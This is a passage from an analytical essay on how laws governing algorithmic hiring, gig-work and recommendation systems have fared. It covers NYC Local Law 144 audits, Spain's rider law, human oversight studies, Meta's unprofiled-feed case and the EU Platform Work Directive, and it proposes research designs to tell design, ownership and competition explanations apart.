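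The auditor compares how often the software advances candidates from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, though the employer needn't provide one unless another law requires it. An employer could therefore comply without changing its software or giving candidates any say beyond the choice not to apply.

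For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. Only 18 employers had published an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It would cover an employer that gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, but probably not one that gives each 50%, even if both used the same software on the same candidates.

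Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance". When an employer has published nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it uses no such software, thinks the law doesn't apply, or is hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) likewise reports that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law.

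There are signs that employers publish audits selectively. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work for auditors said many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that included two ratios below 0.8.

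Employers have a financial reason to do this. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit might give the plaintiff evidence. This fits the broad version of the ownership explanation, in which operators protect their own interests. It doesn't point to investors in particular, because a city agency or a cooperative could also fear being sued.

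Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some of that software may fall outside the law.

Even the published results may look better than they should, because many candidates don't state their sex or race. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 40 candidates didn't state their sex, and 10 of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the software advanced 52 of 140 women, and the ratio falls to 0.74.

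Employers and auditors also often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. To learn whether the software improved under the law, a researcher would have needed to save each audit before it was replaced.

### What the state comptroller found

New York's state comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper, the city's helpline failed to send 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a consultancy's account of the audit, reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

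The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. All 32 came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so even a perfect review would have missed employers that had published no audit.

Non-compliance is weak evidence of motive when nobody enforces the law. Suppose an employer with something to hide has a 90% chance of ignoring the law, and one that is merely busy has an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is then only about 1.1. Local Law 144 has therefore provided little evidence for any of the three explanations so far, though it shows how little a mandate may achieve if operators can decide whether it applies to them.

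The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) has since reported that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and that the department has announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists.

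This change could make the law a better test, because the rule is the same but employers now face a greater risk of getting caught breaking it. Researchers could search the same 391 employers' websites again. If many more had published audits, weak enforcement would probably explain much of the earlier failure to publish. If the researchers could also see internal hiring policies, they could check whether employers had evaded the law by reducing the weight of the software's score to just below the legal threshold.

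Researchers could also make a comparison with other states. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. From October 2027 Connecticut will require a notice when software is a substantial factor in an employment decision, but it will not require an audit. A national employer may use one product in all three places, so the rules would differ while the owner and the software stay the same.

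### What Spain's rider law changed

Spain's rider law, which took effect in August 2021, presumes that delivery-app couriers are employees and entitles unions to information about the algorithms that affect their members' work. The presumption of employment changed how companies used their software, although it isn't strictly a rule about design.

*An incomplete double movement* (2025) is a case study of Just Eat and Uber Eats in Spain, based on 36 interviews and 66 hours of observation between July 2022 and January 2024. The couriers interviewed had permanent contracts with a basic wage and agreed hours, which they consistently considered more secure than self-employment. They had also gained paid leave and better social protection.

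Uber Eats met the new requirements through subcontractors, which employed the couriers. When unions tried to negotiate, Uber Eats referred them to each subcontractor, and by January 2024 the unions hadn't reached an agreement with any of them. In late 2022 Uber Eats went back to using some self-employed couriers. Several subcontractors closed their courier business and laid off their workers, and others reduced their workforces.

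According to the study, Uber Eats' reason was that a major competitor refused to follow the law. That favours the competition explanation, even though the case looks like an owner escaping a costly rule. Just Eat makes the case harder to interpret, because it faced the same market and employed all its couriers directly from the end of 2022. Competition therefore didn't force every company to abandon the new model, at least during the study.

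Glovo, the largest company still using self-employed couriers, provided a further test when it announced in December 2024 that it would switch to employees. If Glovo's lower costs caused Uber Eats' retreat, Uber Eats should have returned to a fully employed workforce after Glovo made the change. If Uber Eats kept using self-employed couriers with no other low-cost rival to match, that would support the ownership explanation.

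### Tighter control of employed couriers

Uber Eats' subcontractors expected couriers to make at least two deliveries an hour and to accept every order unless something unavoidable prevented it. Some also timed couriers at the customer's address and allowed them seven minutes. Missing a target could lead to a formal warning, usually with a deduction from pay, and repeated warnings could lead to dismissal. But the algorithm determined how many orders a courier received, and even the dispatchers didn't know how it allocated them.

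Just Eat measured total delivery time. Its dispatchers could replay a courier's movements from the previous 30 days, and couriers believed that slow times reduced their chances of getting extra hours.

These controls may have replaced others that companies lost when they had to hire couriers as employees. A company that pays €5 per delivery pays nothing while a courier waits. If it pays €10 an hour, each delivery costs €10 in wages at one an hour and €5 at two. Any operator that pays by the hour, including a cooperative, therefore has a reason to push for speed. Close supervision had also been evidence that supposedly self-employed couriers were employees. Once the law presumed employment, companies had less reason to hide that supervision.

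The study can't show how much surveillance increased, because it began about a year after the law took effect and had no earlier measurements of the same couriers. For the years before the law, it relies on other studies of self-employed couriers, which found similar levels of physical and mental fatigue.

Comparing hot weather with rain gives a cleaner test within the same companies. Spain banned outdoor work in dangerous heat unless employers protected their workers, and the ban did protect couriers. No equivalent rule covered rain, and Just Eat's performance figures made no allowance for couriers who slowed down on wet roads. The company's software and owners were the same in both kinds of weather, so the rule probably made the difference. But it protected couriers by requiring work to stop, and gave them no say over the performance measures.

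### Why nobody used the right to see the algorithm

In December 2021, Just Eat signed an agreement with Spain's two main unions that went further than the law by promising a joint committee to review its algorithms. By January 2024 the committee still didn't exist. Union representatives said the company had taken no steps to set it up, and that they hadn't pressed for it either. No union had asked Uber Eats for information about its algorithms.

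The unions gave two reasons: members had more urgent problems, such as faulty payslips and equipment, and the unions lacked the expertise to assess an algorithm. The labour inspectorate was no better prepared. One official said "I wouldn't know what to do" if a complaint arrived.

No union had looked inside an algorithm, so the result doesn't test the design explanation or show whether opening up algorithms helps workers. A better test would give unions at some randomly chosen workplaces a paid technical adviser and then count how many changes they won. If the unions understood the algorithm but still couldn't change it, opacity would not be the main obstacle.

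### Do human reviewers correct errors?

Many laws require a person to review automated decisions or take part in them. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, because they often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong. As a result, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

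Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works, then submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review.

Newer experiments support part of this critique. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair, so their presence didn't prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

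The experiment shows that the problem wasn't the lack of a human in charge. The interviews suggest that ownership could still matter, because reviewers who think about what their employer wants may decide differently for an employer with other aims. But the researchers didn't vary the employer, so they can't show whether a different one would have helped.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype. The civil servants didn't show this bias, possibly because the recent childcare benefits affair had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the scandal may have improved their judgement without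 any change to the software.

A company can also comply in appearance only. Uber told a Dutch court that its staff had reviewed the cases of several drivers whose accounts it had closed, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this human involvement was little more than symbolic. EU law gives people extra protection against fully automated decisions with serious effects, and Uber would have avoided the resulting duties by presenting its decisions as human. That counts as evasion, though the ruling doesn't show who at Uber designed the process or why.

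An operator could separate these causes by randomly assigning reviewers to different conditions. Suppose reviewers with a strict speed target correct 10% of known errors, or 15% if the software shows its reasons. Without the target, they correct 45%, or 50% when it shows its reasons. Removing the target adds 35 percentage points and showing the reasons adds 5, so a law that required only explanations would not address the larger problem.

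A proposed New York City rule could produce records that help researchers test whether design rules change outcomes. According to WilmerHale, companies that use chatbots for customer service would have to offer a way to reach a person and keep logs of every covered conversation for three years. Researchers could use the logs to count how many customers reached a person. They would also need a record of whether that person could change the decision, which matters more for human influence.

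### The EU right to a feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's behaviour or characteristics. This gives users some control over their own feed but no say in how the platform ranks posts for everyone else.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over how it offered this option on Facebook and Instagram. Users could choose a feed without profiling, but the option was hard to find and the apps kept returning them to the profiled feed. In October 2025 a judge in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach and to keep it in place when users reopened the apps. The judge gave Meta two weeks to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal, so the ruling may have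 since changed.

Meta offered an alternative to its profiled feed but made it difficult to keep using, which let the company retain much of what the profiled feed earned. The earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram had found that people were less active on a chronological feed, so Meta had a commercial reason to return them to the profiled one. Competition is a weaker explanation than for Uber Eats because the law also covers Meta's largest rivals, though Meta might still have feared losing users to rivals that complied less fully.

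Low take-up can easily mislead an investigator. If 2% of people use the unprofiled feed, the other 98% may prefer profiling, or they may never have found the alternative. Nearly a quarter of participants in the US experiment on X had already chosen the chronological feed, but the two platforms and their users differ too much to use that figure as a forecast for Facebook.

The Dutch order allows a better comparison because it didn't apply in Belgium. Suppose use of the unprofiled feed rises from 2% to 12% among Dutch users after Meta makes the choice permanent, and from 2% to 3% among Dutch-speaking Belgians. The estimated effect of the redesign is 10 − 1, or 9 percentage points. Meta's interface would have been keeping that share of Dutch users from an option they already wanted.

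Researchers should measure whether people can find, choose and keep the unprofiled feed, rather than whether their opinions change, since switching off X's algorithm had no detectable effect on users' political opinions. Meta has records of who switched and for how long. An outside group could check the interface by asking volunteers to select the unprofiled feed and, for a month, record what they see each time they open the app.

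### What the EU Platform Work Directive will test

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, will extend similar rules to millions of people who find work through apps. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. *GDPoweR* (Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer, 2025) found in September 2025 that none of the five countries it covered (Austria, Belgium, France, Poland and Spain) had done so. A state may miss the deadline or pass a law that takes effect later, so an investigator should date each test from when the national law takes effect.

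Member states must presume that a platform's workers are employees when the facts show that it directs and controls them, although the platform can try to prove otherwise. Most of the rules on automated decisions also protect people who are genuinely self-employed:

- Platforms must tell workers when they use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them, and explain the main factors in those decisions.
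- A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.
- Workers can ask for a review of important decisions and must receive a reply within two weeks.
- Platforms must review the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.
- Platforms may not process certain data, such as workers' emotional state or private conversations.

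The Directive also addresses a weakness of the Spanish law by letting representatives of employed workers call in an expert and requiring a platform with more than 250 workers in a country to pay for one. If Spanish unions began examining algorithms after this change, the cost of expertise was probably an obstacle before it. If they won changes as a result, the opacity of the algorithms was part of the reason couriers had lacked influence.

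Comparisons between countries will need to account for differences in their existing laws. Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer identify four approaches to workers' status: leaving it to the courts, using a category between employee and self-employed, presuming employment, and keeping workers self-employed but giving them extra rights. The presumption of employment will therefore change less in Spain, which already has one, than in a country that has left the matter to its courts. The rules on human decisions may allow a fairer comparison if few platforms already follow them.

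Researchers need data from before each national law takes effect, and they can get some of it without a platform's cooperation by using the GDPoweR project's method. As in the study of Uber drivers' pay, food couriers and ride-hailing drivers in the five countries requested copies of their own data, and some donated them to the project. The project's researchers published their code for analysing and visualising the files. Workers in every country had difficulty getting their data, and some platforms stored far more location data than others, so the files won't be equally complete.

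For each worker, a useful baseline would include:

- Every warning, suspension and account closure, with the reason given and who made the decision
- Each request for review, how long the reply took, and whether the platform changed its decision
- Pay and waiting time per hour, trips offered and trips refused
- The platform's targets, bonuses and forms of tracking

A study should also cover targets, bonuses and tracking, because a platform that has to let a person decide on suspensions may control workers in another way. If suspensions fell but the platform began cutting the hours of the same kinds of workers, counting only suspensions would make the law look successful. Workers should request their records well before the law takes effect, since platforms can take a month or more to reply and may delete older records.

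Regulators can also collect data directly from workers. In September 2026 New York City reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over allegations that it underpaid couriers. According to WilmerHale, the settlement includes a system for workers to send details of their trips straight to the city. A European labour inspectorate with a similar system could compare a platform's reports with workers' own accounts.

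### One rule for public, cooperative and investor-owned operators

The most informative test would apply the same rule to operators with different kinds of owner. For example, anyone who loses access to work through an app could have the right to a reviewer with the power to restore it within two weeks. The operators would include city transport services, drivers' cooperatives and investor-owned ride-hailing companies. Each explanation predicts a different pattern among operators that had no such reviewer before:

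| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Design | Drivers gain about the same influence under all three kinds of owner and keep it |
| Ownership | Drivers gain less, or soon lose what they gained, where the operator profited from the old design, and substitute controls appear there |
| Competition | Drivers' gains fade wherever operators face rivals outside the rule, whoever owns them |

The comparison has to account for operators that already have the required feature. In the earlier ride-hailing example, 90% of investor-owned systems and 20% of cooperative ones had tight control. Replacing tight control with easy override raised drivers' scores by 15 points under either type of owner. A law requiring easy override would therefore raise the average score by 13.5 points in the investor-owned systems but by only 3 in the cooperatives. The law would appear to work better under investors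 because more of their systems had to change.

A study's ability to detect a difference between two kinds of owner depends more on the number of operators than on the number of drivers, because drivers for one company share its software and managers. Suppose the change in drivers' influence varies between operators with a standard deviation of 12 points. Researchers would then need about 23 operators under each kind of owner to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 90 to detect a 5-point difference.

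Researchers may struggle to find that many cooperatives in one country, so they may have to combine data from several countries. Public operators can also be hard to find. City & State (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use, and agencies that disclose their systems may be better run than those that don't. Researchers could add systems found in purchasing records and staff interviews.

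The main outcome to measure should be the share of all wrongful suspensions, including those nobody appealed, that reviewers reverse. Independent assessors could identify wrongful suspensions by blindly reviewing a sample of cases, the same method that helps to interpret an override rate. A survey should also ask drivers whether they got any rule changes they requested, because an operator may correct individual mistakes without changing the suspension policy.

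Researchers should take at least three measurements in the year before anyone expects the rule, then measure again six months, two years and four years after it takes effect. The early results would show whether operators had complied. By the later measurements, managers would have had time to find substitute controls, and cooperatives would have had time to feel pressure from their rivals. If there were enough operators, a government could also randomly choose which ones start a year later. That would help rule out other causes, but comparing the rule's effect across kinds of owner would then take about four times as many operators.

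Before the rule takes effect, researchers should also record what each operator gains from the old design, since public bodies and cooperatives can benefit from controlling people too. If drivers gained least under the operators with the most to lose, operators' interests would explain the result better than public or private ownership would.
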